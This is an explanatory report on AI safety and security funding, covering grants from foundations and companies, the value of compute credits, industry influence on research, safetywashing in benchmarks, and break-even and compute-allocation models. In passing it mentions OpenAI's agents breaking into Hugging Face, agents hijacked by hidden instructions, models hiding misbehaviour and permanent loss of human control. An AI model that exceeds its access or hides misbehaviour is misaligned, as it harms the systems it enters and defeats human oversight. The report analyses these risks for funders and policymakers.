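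The leading companies' joint fund is small. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, joined several philanthropists in late 2023 to put over $10 million into an AI Safety Fund. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* says the fund chose its latest projects from more than 100 proposals. Schmidt Sciences, a charity founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Wendy Schmidt, gave about as much on its own in February 2025, when it awarded $10 million to 27 AI safety projects.

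Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has funded AI safety for about a decade. Most of its money has come from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, up by more than 50%. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that the organization is on track to give $2 billion in 2026. These totals include global health, farm animal welfare and other causes besides AI. Its AI safety commitments include about $40 million for a call for technical safety proposals in early 2025 and $36 million that November for Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control.

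| Funder | Sum | Period | How much is for AI safety and security? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, pledge | $25 billion | None given | Unknown; shared with medical research |
| OpenAI Foundation, approved grants | $1 billion | Eight months to December 2026 | Unknown; more than $130 million for resilience in preparation by June |
| OpenAI, cyber-defence | $1 billion | Unclear | All, in tools, training and technical help |
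| Anthropic, Project Glasswing | Up to $104 million | Unclear | All, of which $4 million is cash |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million | Since late 2023 | All |
| Schmidt Sciences, safety grants | $10 million | Awarded in 2025 | All |
| Coefficient Giving | $2 billion | 2026, expected | Unknown; covers many causes |

### What model credits are worth

The cost of credits to a company depends mostly on how busy its chips are. Running a researcher's experiment on idle chips costs little more than the electricity, but when all the chips are in use, the experiment takes capacity from a paying customer and the cost is the lost sale. Gan notes that, according to Anthropic's filing, demand for the company's compute has historically exceeded what it had available. The claim that credits cost a company almost nothing may therefore be wrong, at least for popular models at busy times.

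The value of donated credits to a laboratory depends on what it would have bought without them. Suppose a company gives a university laboratory $1 million in credits that expire after a year. The laboratory had already budgeted $200,000 for that company's models, so the first $200,000 of credits saves it that much cash. It uses another $500,000 of credits on extra experiments, for which it would have paid at most $200,000. The last $300,000 expires unused, so the gift is worth $400,000 to the laboratory in total.

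The company has supplied $700,000 of model use at list price. If it had spare chips, and running the models costs 30% of the list price, the gift cost it $210,000. This is an efficient way to give, since the laboratory gains almost twice that. But if the company had to turn away customers who would have paid full price, the gift cost it $700,000, and a cheque for $500,000 would have left both the company and the laboratory better off.

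The 40 cents and the 30% are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If OpenAI and Anthropic's offer of up to £200 million to the British biosecurity laboratory is worth 40% of its face value, it is equivalent to at most £80 million in cash.

List prices can also understate what a grant is worth. A safety tester may want an unreleased model, or a version that the company hasn't trained to refuse dangerous requests. Neither is normally for sale, so a small grant with such access may be worth more than a large one without it.

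### Does company money steer the research?

A company can influence the field by paying for research on some questions and not others, even if it doesn't tell researchers what to conclude. Credits do this almost automatically, because they only work on the giver's products. Thinking Machines' grants, for example, pay for the use of Tinker, its service for retraining models. The company suggests topics, such as how to improve a model's defensive skills more than its offensive ones, but welcomes other ideas. Still, someone who wants to interview officials or examine past leaks to study whether companies should publish model weights at all has little use for Tinker credits.

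The best evidence that industry funding can affect results comes from medicine. In 2017, Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed 75 papers on drug and device research for Cochrane, a medical research network. They found that company-sponsored studies were about 27% more likely than others to report favourable results on effectiveness and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. AI safety grants differ from drug trials in that the funder often wants the researcher to find faults. A company gains when an outsider discovers a jailbreak it can fix, but it gains much less from evidence that a finished model is too dangerous to release. I expect the medical comparison to hold best for research that could produce such evidence.

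Research on AI offers more indirect evidence. Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found few or none on how several AI systems might fail together, or on designs that would be safe from the start, and expected companies to have little reason to fill these gaps. If outside grants follow the same priorities, the gaps will remain. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that universities find it harder to reproduce or challenge what companies report as data, compute and skilled staff move into private laboratories. Neither work measures whether a grant changed what a researcher studied or published, so the size of the effect on AI safety research is unknown.

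Foundation money isn't necessarily independent either. The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2026) reported that other non-profits were concerned about the OpenAI Foundation's independence and accountability. The foundation has a conflict of interest because its own wealth could fall if a grantee showed that OpenAI should delay a profitable model and the company agreed.

Coefficient Giving is more independent of the AI companies, but may become less so. Tuna said in a conversation published by Stanford PACS that over $200 million of its 2025 giving came from donors other than her and Moskovitz. Anthropic's executives favour it as a place to give, though Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Berger also said that if Anthropic and OpenAI go public as planned, new donors could give roughly $40 billion a year to all causes.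 This assumes they spend 10% a year of an estimated $370 billion in new charitable assets.

Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI brought in Redwood to help analyse the breach, and Redwood could be blunt because it had a large grant from Coefficient. But if such grants come to depend on AI shares, a market crash could cut the budgets of the people checking AI systems while hospitals and banks keep using those systems.

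Funders can limit their influence in several ways. They can give unrestricted grants, as the OpenAI Foundation does in its community programme, where recipients may use any company's AI tools or none. They can also let someone else choose the projects. The Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, ran the AI Safety Fund at first, but the Frontier Model Forum took over in 2025 after Meridian closed. Companies that contribute to the Alignment Project leave AISI, a public body, in charge of it. These arrangements work less well if researchers need the same funder to renew their grants every year, so longer grants also help.

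Some research can be funded without company money. According to UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*, the Hewlett Foundation, whose fortune comes from an older computer business, gave $3.4 million to a team studying whether AI models' scores on biology tests predict what they can do in a real laboratory. The answer could embarrass companies that rely on such tests to decide whether a model is safe to release. But a team with independent funding still needs a company's permission to test a model before its release.

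## How is the spending expected to reduce risk?

Spending reduces risk only indirectly. It has to pay for skilled people and compute, and those people have to produce a method or finding that works. Someone then has to adopt it, and its use has to make harm less likely or less severe. If any of these steps fails, a funder can spend everything it promised without reducing risk.

### Why adoption matters so much

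Suppose a government funds research on a tool that detects when someone has hijacked an AI agent with hidden instructions. Without the tool, companies that use such agents face a 10% chance of a serious incident each year. The programme has an 80% chance of finding the staff and compute it needs. If it does, it has a 40% chance of producing a tool that works outside the laboratory, and a working tool has a 15% chance of reaching the companies that need it. Using the tool halves the chance of an incident.

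Multiplying these numbers (0.8 × 0.4 × 0.15 × 0.5) gives 0.024, so on average the programme cuts the risk by 2.4%, from 10% a year to 9.76%. If adoption were certain, the cut would be 16%.

| Programme | Staff and compute | Working tool | Adoption | Effect in use | Average cut in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 40% | 15% | 50% | 2.4% |
| More research | 80% | 60% | 15% | 50% | 3.6% |
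| More help with adoption | 80% | 40% | 60% | 50% | 9.6% |

The numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any programme of this kind. Raising any one probability by half raises the total effect by half, and the lowest probability has the most room to rise.

In cyber-security, getting new defences adopted is often the weak step. Heaton (2026) reports in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has argued that attackers face mostly technical problems, while defenders need a budget, a time to take systems offline and someone willing to accept the blame if an update breaks something. A better tool doesn't provide any of these. Similarly, Otto (2026) reports in *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* that security executives said AI was finding software flaws faster than anyone could fix them.

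Funders can plan for adoption from the start. Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, proposes a consortium led by DARPA and the National Science Foundation. Companies would contribute compute credits and model access. In return, they would see the results early and keep the right to sell products based on them. This would involve the likely adopters before the research was finished.

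When only some companies adopt security research, the benefit can be smaller than their share of the industry, because attackers choose their targets. If five companies hold equally capable models and four of them protect their weights much better, a thief can target the fifth. The chance of a theft may barely fall, even though 80% of the industry has adopted the research. For a method that prevents accidents, 80% adoption should bring close to 80% of the benefit, because preventing accidents at some companies doesn't make them more likely at the others.

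The estimate also depends on what would have happened without the grant. If a company would have built the same tool a year later, the grant has bought one year of protection.

### Would companies pay for the research anyway?

The usual economic argument for public funding is that companies gain only part of the benefit of safety research. Suppose a study costs £10 million and would save each of five competing developers £4 million, and the public another £30 million. The total benefit is £50 million, but no developer will spend £10 million to save £4 million, and each would prefer a rival to pay. Economists call the benefit to rivals a spillover.

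The five developers could solve this problem by each paying £2 million into a joint fund. But if the study cost £25 million, they wouldn't fund it even jointly, because together they would save only £20 million, although the study would be worth twice its cost to society as a whole. Industry funds can therefore address spillovers between companies, but not harm to outsiders.

Timing makes the problem worse. Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that exploratory research needs a large sum upfront, before anyone knows whether it will succeed. Many AI companies are also losing money and have to show investors rapid growth, so their managers may reasonably worry more about falling behind this year than about a rare, possible catastrophe in ten years. Bengio and colleagues note that a company that delays a model for extra tests may also lose customers to a less careful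 rival.

An obvious objection is that companies already have good commercial reasons to make their products safe. Trout accepts this for frequent, visible failures. Customers dislike hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), so a developer that eliminated them would have a large advantage over its competitors. Kraprayoon expects companies to fix chatbots that give bad customer service and self-driving cars that crash.

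But Kraprayoon expects them to neglect three other kinds of work. Basic research on why models develop unexpected abilities brings little immediate revenue. Protecting AI infrastructure against foreign governments takes years and requires several companies to coordinate. And nobody has much reason to prevent failures that many companies' agents cause together, because it may be unclear who is liable.

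Securing a model's weights benefits both the developer and the people a stolen model could harm. A developer will stop paying for security when another pound spent on it saves the company less than a pound, even if it would save those people much more.

The direct evidence that companies spend too little is weaker than the theory. Trout cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts said safety research should have higher priority. This is an opinion about priorities, and the respondents may not know what companies spend. Trout, who proposes compulsory insurance as one remedy, also works for a company that insures AI risks.

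Public money could also replace private money instead of adding to it. ARI's *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack* gives a reassuring example from medicine, where funding from the US National Institutes of Health increased the number of biotechnology patents without crowding out private investment. But patents let companies profit from their discoveries, and much AI safety research offers no such reward. So there may be less private spending to crowd out, but companies may also add less of their own.

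### Ways to lower the risk

Research can make the models themselves less faulty. A few developers supply the models behind many products, so a developer that adopts a better training method can protect millions of users with its next release. The improvement doesn't reach open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

Preventing theft leaves the model unchanged but keeps it where its developer can monitor it. It also delays other groups from getting the same abilities.

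Stronger defences in society help against any model an attacker might use, including a stolen one. But thousands of hospitals, water utilities and laboratories may have to adopt them separately, so they usually take the longest to reach everyone.

Some research produces only information, which reduces risk only if someone acts on it. When an evaluation finds a dangerous ability, the developer can delay the release or add a safeguard, or a government can respond. If the developer would release the model whatever the evaluation found, the evaluation has little value for that decision.

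Research can also give people more time to respond, or help them respond faster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares the interval between important new AI capabilities with the time society needs to assess each one and respond. If new capabilities arrive every four months and an adequate response takes nine, society is still dealing with one when the next two arrive. Ready-made tests could shorten the response time, while preventing theft or agreeing to slow development could lengthen the interval between new capabilities.

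Existing safeguards may already cover a new capability, so a response time longer than the interval doesn't prove that the danger is growing. The gap between capability and control widens only if capability grows faster. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) gives a reason to expect this once AI systems do much of the research. AI may speed up capability research more than safety research, because progress in capability is easier to measure, particularly if a model hides its misbehaviour.

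These approaches work best in combination. If three safeguards each stop 80% of attacks, and their failures are unrelated, 0.8% of attacks get through all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If the same attacks defeat all three, 20% get through. A mediocre safeguard that fails for different reasons may therefore be a better use of funding than a slight improvement to one already in use.

### Developing protective technology first

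Much of this spending follows an idea called differential technological development, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002. He argued that governments can rarely stop a technology with large commercial potential but can influence which technologies arrive first. He said they should try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. In biology, for example, this would mean having vaccines and sensors ready before many people can make a biological weapon.

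Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has popularised a related idea called defensive acceleration, or d/acc. His *d/acc* (2025) adds the condition that protective technology should not concentrate power. He imagines a future outbreak in which air filters and cheap personal virus detectors provide most of the protection, and clinics can make a vaccine from openly published instructions. People would be safer without having to trust one government or company. By this standard, a defensive AI tool that anyone can run is more attractive than one that only a few approved organisations may use.

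Funders can use these two ideas to judge a project by whether it helps defenders more than attackers, though this can be hard to know in advance. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, gives the example of a missile shield, which looks defensive but may make a country more willing to strike first because it feels safe from retaliation. Similarly, a developer that trusts a safeguard too much could release a more dangerous AI model. Nielsen also notes that Bostrom's original list of technologies to promote included surveillance and superintelligence, which many people now consider dangerous. Nielsen therefore recommends that independent people regularly reassess such judgements.

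The reasoning fails if a tool helps both sides equally. An AI system that finds software flaws can help attackers exploit them or defenders fix them, so its effect depends on who uses it first and how quickly defenders can install fixes. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) suggests giving defenders earlier or better access, and sets out options from promoting wide use to denying access by default. Defenders keep this advantage only until attackers obtain an equally good model.

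Even tools that clearly favour defence may not be enough. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on them if dangerous AI spreads widely, because defences would have to work in every important area. Excellent cyber-security, for example, would not stop an engineered virus.

Speeding up science in general might also reduce risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) models a world in which large organisations use the newest technology for defence, while dangerous small groups are some years behind. If technology improves by a fraction *g* each year and the small groups lag by *T* years, the ratio of defensive to offensive capability is proportional to (1 + *g*) to the power *T*. With a ten-year lag, raising annual growth from 3% to 6% increases the ratio by about a third.

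This advantage shrinks if AI gives small groups early access to new technology. If they immediately obtain half of the capabilities they would otherwise lack, the same increase in growth improves the ratio by only about 12%. If they obtain all of them, faster science doesn't help. The model is also of little use if the danger comes from the large organisations themselves, or from a frontier AI model that its developer can't control.

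### Does safety research make AI more capable?

Safety research may speed up AI development. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. This makes the chatbots less likely to give harmful answers, but also more useful and easier to sell. Trout suggests that hallucinations have caused only small accidents so far because unreliable models aren't used for high-stakes work such as core banking. Research that made models more reliable would remove that obstacle, and the extra revenue could pay for more powerful models.

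A related objection is that some research labelled "safety" is ordinary product development. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) measured more than general ability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, converted them to a common scale, and found the weighted combination that varied most between models. They used each model's value on this combination, which accounted for about 71% of the variation in scores, as its capability score.

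They then compared the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. They treated anything below 40% as low.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts correctly | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
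| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get around refusals | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's view | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks they studied closely tracked general capability. A company could therefore train a larger model, report a higher score on one of these benchmarks and call it progress on safety. They call this safetywashing, and warn that companies may do it for public relations and researchers may do it to win grants. They recommend that anyone who publishes a new safety benchmark also report its correlation with capability.

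The results also help funders choose projects. A problem that shrinks as models improve may need little extra money. Funding is likely to help more where larger models do no better or do worse, as they did on sycophancy and dangerous biological knowledge.

However, a correlation across models doesn't show what a particular technique does to one model. TruthfulQA is a poor way to decide which of two companies has done more for safety, but researchers can still use it to compare a model before and after a change in training. Ren and colleagues accept this comparison in principle but found that later researchers often abandon such controls.

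Newer tests of AI agents have similar problems. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports results from four safety benchmarks run on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. One benchmark, R-Judge, asks a model to decide whether records of agents' behaviour are unsafe. Models with higher scores on a general knowledge test tended to do better on R-Judge when the measure credited correct answers about both safe and unsafe behaviour (a correlation of 0.71). The correlation was only 0.16 for correctly recognising safe behaviour, so the link with capability depended on how the researchers scored the same answers.

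R-Judge's main score also rewarded a useless strategy, labeling every record "unsafe". About 53% of the records are unsafe, so a program that did this would catch every unsafe record but be right only 53% of the time. It would still score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. A funder who paid for improvements in that score could get a model that flagged more records as unsafe without judging them more accurately.

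Wang and colleagues also show that small comparisons can be unreliable. Among seven models, doing well on one part of R-Judge seemed to go with doing badly (a correlation of −0.64) on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks, but the relationship disappeared with 18 models. The exact percentages from Ren and colleagues' 26 older models may also not hold for current ones.

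Other recent work suggests that researchers can improve safety without adding much general capability. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that training aimed at safe behaviour made agents much less vulnerable than larger scale alone would predict. *ReSI* (2026) tested a safety-training method on four models. Scores on a broad knowledge test changed by between −0.9 and +2.3 percentage points for three models and fell further for the fourth. These were single runs, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

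Researchers can also miss side effects that they don't measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) tested for lost capability only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and instruction-following, and acknowledges that its methods may have harmed other abilities.

Capability gains from safety work have some benefit, since companies are more likely to adopt a safety method that also improves the product. The objection to these gains hardly applies to some of the spending, such as better locks on data centres or screening of DNA orders. It is strongest for work on making models more reliable and useful, which companies already have good reasons to fund themselves.

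### Can research replace binding rules?

Funding research is politically easier than regulating, because companies that might object to a rule are often happy to take part in a study. A government could therefore announce a research programme and postpone the rules, saying that it needs more evidence. Sometimes it would be right that it does. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm.

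Some early AI rules have become outdated. Several governments use training-compute thresholds to decide which models need extra precautions. Developers have since found that a model can do better by using more compute when it answers, which these thresholds don't count. Buterin makes a similar criticism of SB 1047, a Californian bill from 2024 that applied mainly to models costing over $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had reported training a leading model for about $6 million. Better tests would let lawmakers base rules on a model's capabilities instead of its training cost.

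Much of this research depends on rules, or at least on restraint by developers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) observes that a large part of safety research tests models for dangerous abilities, and that these tests are much less useful if nobody can hold back a model that fails. Racing also leaves less time for research. If developers replace their models twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI in their own work.

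Buterin came to a similar view of defensive acceleration. He was most convinced by the criticism that superintelligence might be only about six years away, too soon to build all the defences, so governments would also have to slow the dangerous technology. He would begin with legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI system hacks and then uses to cause harm. Liability would give companies a reason to adopt existing security research. If it proved too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for a year or two.

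Better defences would protect people even where rules don't apply. Buterin expects governments to exempt their own armed forces from rules, and a national law can't bind a criminal who downloads a model abroad. Research is most likely to work without new rules if the organisation that adopts it also benefits, as when a bank repairs its own software.

Rules matter more when one company bears the cost and other people get the benefit. Under the voluntary arrangement in the pending House bill, for example, staff at the American testing centre could warn a developer that its model might help someone make a biological weapon, but the developer would still decide whether to release it.

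## How much spending would be justified?

A funder that can't predict what research will achieve can still work out how much it must achieve to be worth its cost. Economists call this break-even analysis. If a programme costs *C* and lowers the probability of a disaster by Δ*p*, and the disaster would cause a loss of *L*, the programme pays for itself when Δ*p* × *L* is greater than *C*.

### The smallest reduction that pays

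Suppose a government is considering a $10 billion research programme because it fears that someone will use AI to start a pandemic that kills a million Americans. American policymakers value existing lives at around $10 million each, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025). The loss would therefore be $10 trillion, before counting any economic damage. To justify its cost, the programme has to lower the probability of the pandemic by at least 0.1 percentage points ($10 billion divided by $10 trillion). If the probability was initially 1%, the research has to reduce it by at least a tenth.

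The threshold depends heavily on the disaster the government has in mind:

| Disaster | Loss | Smallest reduction that justifies $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cyberattack | $100 billion | 10 percentage points |
| Pandemic that kills a million Americans | $10 trillion | 0.1 percentage points |
| Death of everyone in the United States | $3.4 quadrillion | 0.0003 percentage points |

The hypothetical programme in the previous section, which few companies adopted, cut risk by an average of 2.4%. That would lower a 1% risk by 0.024 percentage points, so at a cost of $10 billion the programme would break even only if the potential loss were about $42 trillion. The version that gave adopters more help cut risk by 9.6%, so at the same cost it would break even at a loss of about $10 trillion.

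Break-even analysis is least useful for the largest disasters. Nobody can tell whether a research programme has reduced the risk by 0.0003 percentage points (three chances in a million) or not at all, so almost any proposal can pass the test. A programme that passes may still be a poor choice if another would remove more risk for the same money.

*Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security* (RAND, March 2026) applies break-even analysis to a large, hypothetical American programme. According to the discussion site Society Speaks (2026), it analyses whether such an investment "could be justified" under various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs. Congress has appropriated nothing close to $10 billion for this purpose, and the known federal sums for 2026 are in the tens of millions.

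Smaller incidents could justify spending even without the risk of extinction or a pandemic. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects "normal accidents" with AI, the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that are bound to happen in complicated, tightly connected systems. Jackson cites earlier RAND scenarios in which single incidents cost from millions of dollars to billions. If such incidents cost a country $20 billion a year in total, a programme costing $1 billion a year would pay for itself by preventing 5% of the damage. Because frequent incidents leave records, it would also be possible to check whether the programme had done so.

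Jackson adds a benefit that a simple break-even calculation leaves out. A country that handles accidents well keeps more of what it gains from AI, so it could eventually overtake a rival that developed advanced AI first but suffered more disruption.

### Jones's share of GDP

Jones compares the danger from AI with Covid-19. During the pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP, through reduced economic activity, to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk of an AI catastrophe over the next decade is at least that high.

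If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year, or about 5% of GDP. This is the most that people should pay to remove the whole risk, and the limit would be half as high if the money removed only half of it.

Jones then builds a model to find the best amount to spend. In its simplest form, a society has income *y*, spends *x* on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, *c* = *y* − *x*. The probability of catastrophe is δ(*x*), which falls as spending rises. People get wellbeing *u*(*c*) from what they consume now and, if they survive, a future worth *V*, which they discount by a factor β because it comes later. They choose *x* to maximise

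*u*(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) β*V*.

At the best level of spending, *u*′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*) β*V*. The left side is the wellbeing people lose by consuming one dollar less. The right side is the extra chance of survival that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of surviving. If the right side is larger, people should spend more.

The same condition can be written as a ratio of spending to consumption:

*x*/*c* = η × δ × *v*.

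Here δ is the risk that remains, *v* is the value of surviving divided by the value of consumption over the period, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%.

Suppose the period is ten years, each person consumes $1 million in that time, and a life is worth $10 million, so *v* is 10. With the remaining risk fixed at 1%, the justified level of spending depends on η. If η is 0.5, people should spend 5% as much on safety as on consumption. If η is 0.1, they should spend 1%, and if it is 0.01, only 0.1%.

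Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios considered, even if people place no value on future generations. Klement, in *preventing the terminator scenario*, reports that the best amount in the main case is about four times the American defence budget. It falls to 8.3% of GDP if the risk is half as large, and to 5.9% if mitigation can remove only 20% of the risk instead of half. It rises to 29.5% if people also value the welfare of later generations. Uncertainty about how well mitigation works therefore matters at least as much as uncertainty about the size of the risk.

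Jones's lower figure, 1% of GDP, is roughly $300 billion a year for the United States. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each took about 0.4% of GDP, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. A government spending two and a half times that share would struggle to find enough useful research to fund.

But the Covid comparison suggests a broader meaning of "spending". Most of the 4% was output that people gave up by staying at home. If a government delayed a profitable AI model for six months to reduce risk, the lost output would count as spending too. So would stockpiles of masks, or staff to repair hospital computers. Jones describes the danger of someone using a future chatbot to design a very lethal virus whose symptoms take three weeks to appear. Much of the defence against that would be ordinary public health. A result of 1% of GDP is therefore not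 an estimate of how much AI laboratories should receive.

The calculation is also harder to apply to one country than to the world. American spending could protect people elsewhere, in which case counting only American lives would understate its value. But it could fail to protect Americans if the dangerous model came from a country that had spent nothing.

### Dividing a developer's compute

Gan's model, which came up earlier in connection with compute, concerns a single developer instead of a whole economy. The developer divides its compute among capability research (*x*), safety research (*s*) and serving customers (*i*), and the three shares have to add up to the whole:

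*x* + *s* + *i* = 1.

In the baseline, capability research gets 50%, safety 5% and customers 45%. Gan models the developer over 18 months, from when AI can automate coding to when it outperforms top human experts. The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Some of the risk accumulates with every month that a dangerous AI model is in use, and some comes from each step up in capability, however quickly the developer takes it. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers all later risk by the same proportion.

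A regulator wants to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible, but can't let customers lose too much or let any advance in capability be delayed by more than 12 months. In the main comparison, customers may lose services worth 11.5% of what they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months of average service.

The developer can raise the safety share from 5% to a constant 14.8% of compute by taking compute from customers, while capability research keeps its 50%. This lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. If the developer does more of the safety work early, the probability falls to 51% with the same loss to customers. This front-loaded policy starts with more than a third of all compute in safety research and returns to 5% by the midpoint of capability progress. Safety knowledge gained early protects against nearly all of the later danger. Customers also lose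 less when the developer takes compute early, because the models they use are still relatively weak.

The front-loaded policy nearly halves the total hazard whether Gan starts from a 25% or a 75% probability of catastrophe, although the probability falls by more percentage points in the 75% case. The total hazard, *H*, is the risk added up over time, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). In the 25% case, the policy cuts *H* from 0.29 to 0.15, which lowers the probability to 14%. In the 75% case, it cuts *H* from 1.39 to 0.71, which lowers the probability to 51%.

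None of these percentages is a forecast. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan uses 25% as a lower alternative. Gan also set the productivity of safety research to match a judgement that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the probability from 75% to 40%. The model calculates what follows from that assumed productivity but can't test whether the assumption is correct.

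The model also leaves out much that would make the policy difficult. In the model, the regulator can see how the developer uses every unit of compute and can enforce the split. There is only one developer, and the 12-month limit stands in for its rivals. In the baseline, the danger ends when the 18 months are over.

### Who should give up the compute?

Taking compute from customers deprives them of services now but doesn't delay better models. Taking it from capability research does delay them, but also gives safety researchers more time before each one arrives. Halving the capability share extends the 18 months by only about four months, because research slows by less than half and the developer's total compute keeps doubling every six months.

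In the main comparison, a unit of compute taken from capability research removes 25% more hazard than a unit taken from customers. But taking it from capability research causes delay, so the better source depends on how much customers lose by waiting. At the end of the period, the developer no longer needs compute for capability research. If all of that compute can serve customers, their share rises to 95%, so they lose a lot with each month of delay and the compute should come from them instead. If their share stays at 45% because the freed chips are unsuited to serving them, they lose little from delay and the compute should come from capability research. Gan puts the dividing line at a customer share of 63.5%.

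The threshold for contributing depends on the share of compute that a developer already spends on capability research. If that share is above 64%, the developer loses so little by slowing the research that it should contribute whatever happens afterwards. Anthropic seems to be above that level on its 2026 accounts, since at least 73% of its compute spending didn't go on paying customers. But that spending includes free users and internal work, so capability research could still be below 64%. Gan cites estimates that OpenAI put about three-quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. A rule based on one year's accounts could therefore be wrong the next year.

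The result also depends on how productive safety research is. Slowing down helps because researchers learn during the extra time, but the world also spends longer with each dangerous model. If safety research is less than about 16% as productive as assumed, the longer exposure outweighs the learning, and taking compute from capability research removes less hazard than taking it from customers.

A regulator would have to choose a policy without knowing any of this for certain. Gan tries 13 versions of how safety research might work and looks for a constant split that does tolerably well in all of them. In the ten versions where safety work doesn't also advance capability, the chosen split comes within 0.15 percentage points of the best constant split. Where it does advance capability, the gap can reach 5.9 points, because the best split includes much more safety research. In this exercise,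 finding out whether safety work speeds up capability is worth more than finding out how productive it is.

### Target shares

Several people have proposed a fixed share for safety instead of a calculated one. The best-known target comes from *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), a *Science* article by Yoshua Bengio and others, which calls for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had at the time to safety. In Gan's baseline, safety gets 5% of all compute.

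These percentages are shares of different totals. Gan's 5% is a share of a total that includes customers' compute. Counting only the two kinds of research raises it to 9%, and raises the 14.8% that customers can fund to 23%.

Gan's formulas also give a rough estimate of what the one-third target would involve, if compute stands in for the research budget. If capability research keeps its 50% of compute, safety needs 25%, which leaves customers with 25% instead of 45%. Customers would then lose about a quarter of the value of their services during the 18 months, more than twice the loss the regulator allows in the main comparison. If customers keep their 45%, capability research has to fall to about 37%, and the 18 months stretch to nearly 20, a fairly short delay.

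Few organisations publish a share to compare with the target. According to Gan, Anthropic said that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026, though a single week may not be typical. *Trust Issues*, a Federation of American Scientists analysis of the National Science Foundation's AI funding, found that about 6% a year went to robustness (keeping a system reliable when its inputs are unusual or hostile) and about 2% each to fairness and to understanding how models reach their answers. Privacy research had risen from 0.1% to about 5%. These four areas add up to around 15%, but much of the work on fairness and privacy has little bearing on catastrophic risk.

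A fixed share of a company's budget is easy to understand as a target, and safety funding grows automatically when the company expands. But the right share depends on how much good safety research is available to fund, which may not grow in line with the budget. A target would also give companies another reason for safetywashing, which means presenting other work as safety research.

Funders can instead set a budget for a particular job. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants Congress to give the American testing centre at least $84 million a year, more than eight times its 2026 funding ceiling. At NIST's average cost of about $600,000 per position, that would support 140 people. Legislators can settle whether the centre needs 140 people more easily than whether a third is the right share.

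### Comparison with industry spending

Public spending on AI safety and security is tiny compared with what the largest technology companies invest. *Fortune* reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together, these plans total up to $740 billion, mostly for data centres and the equipment in them.

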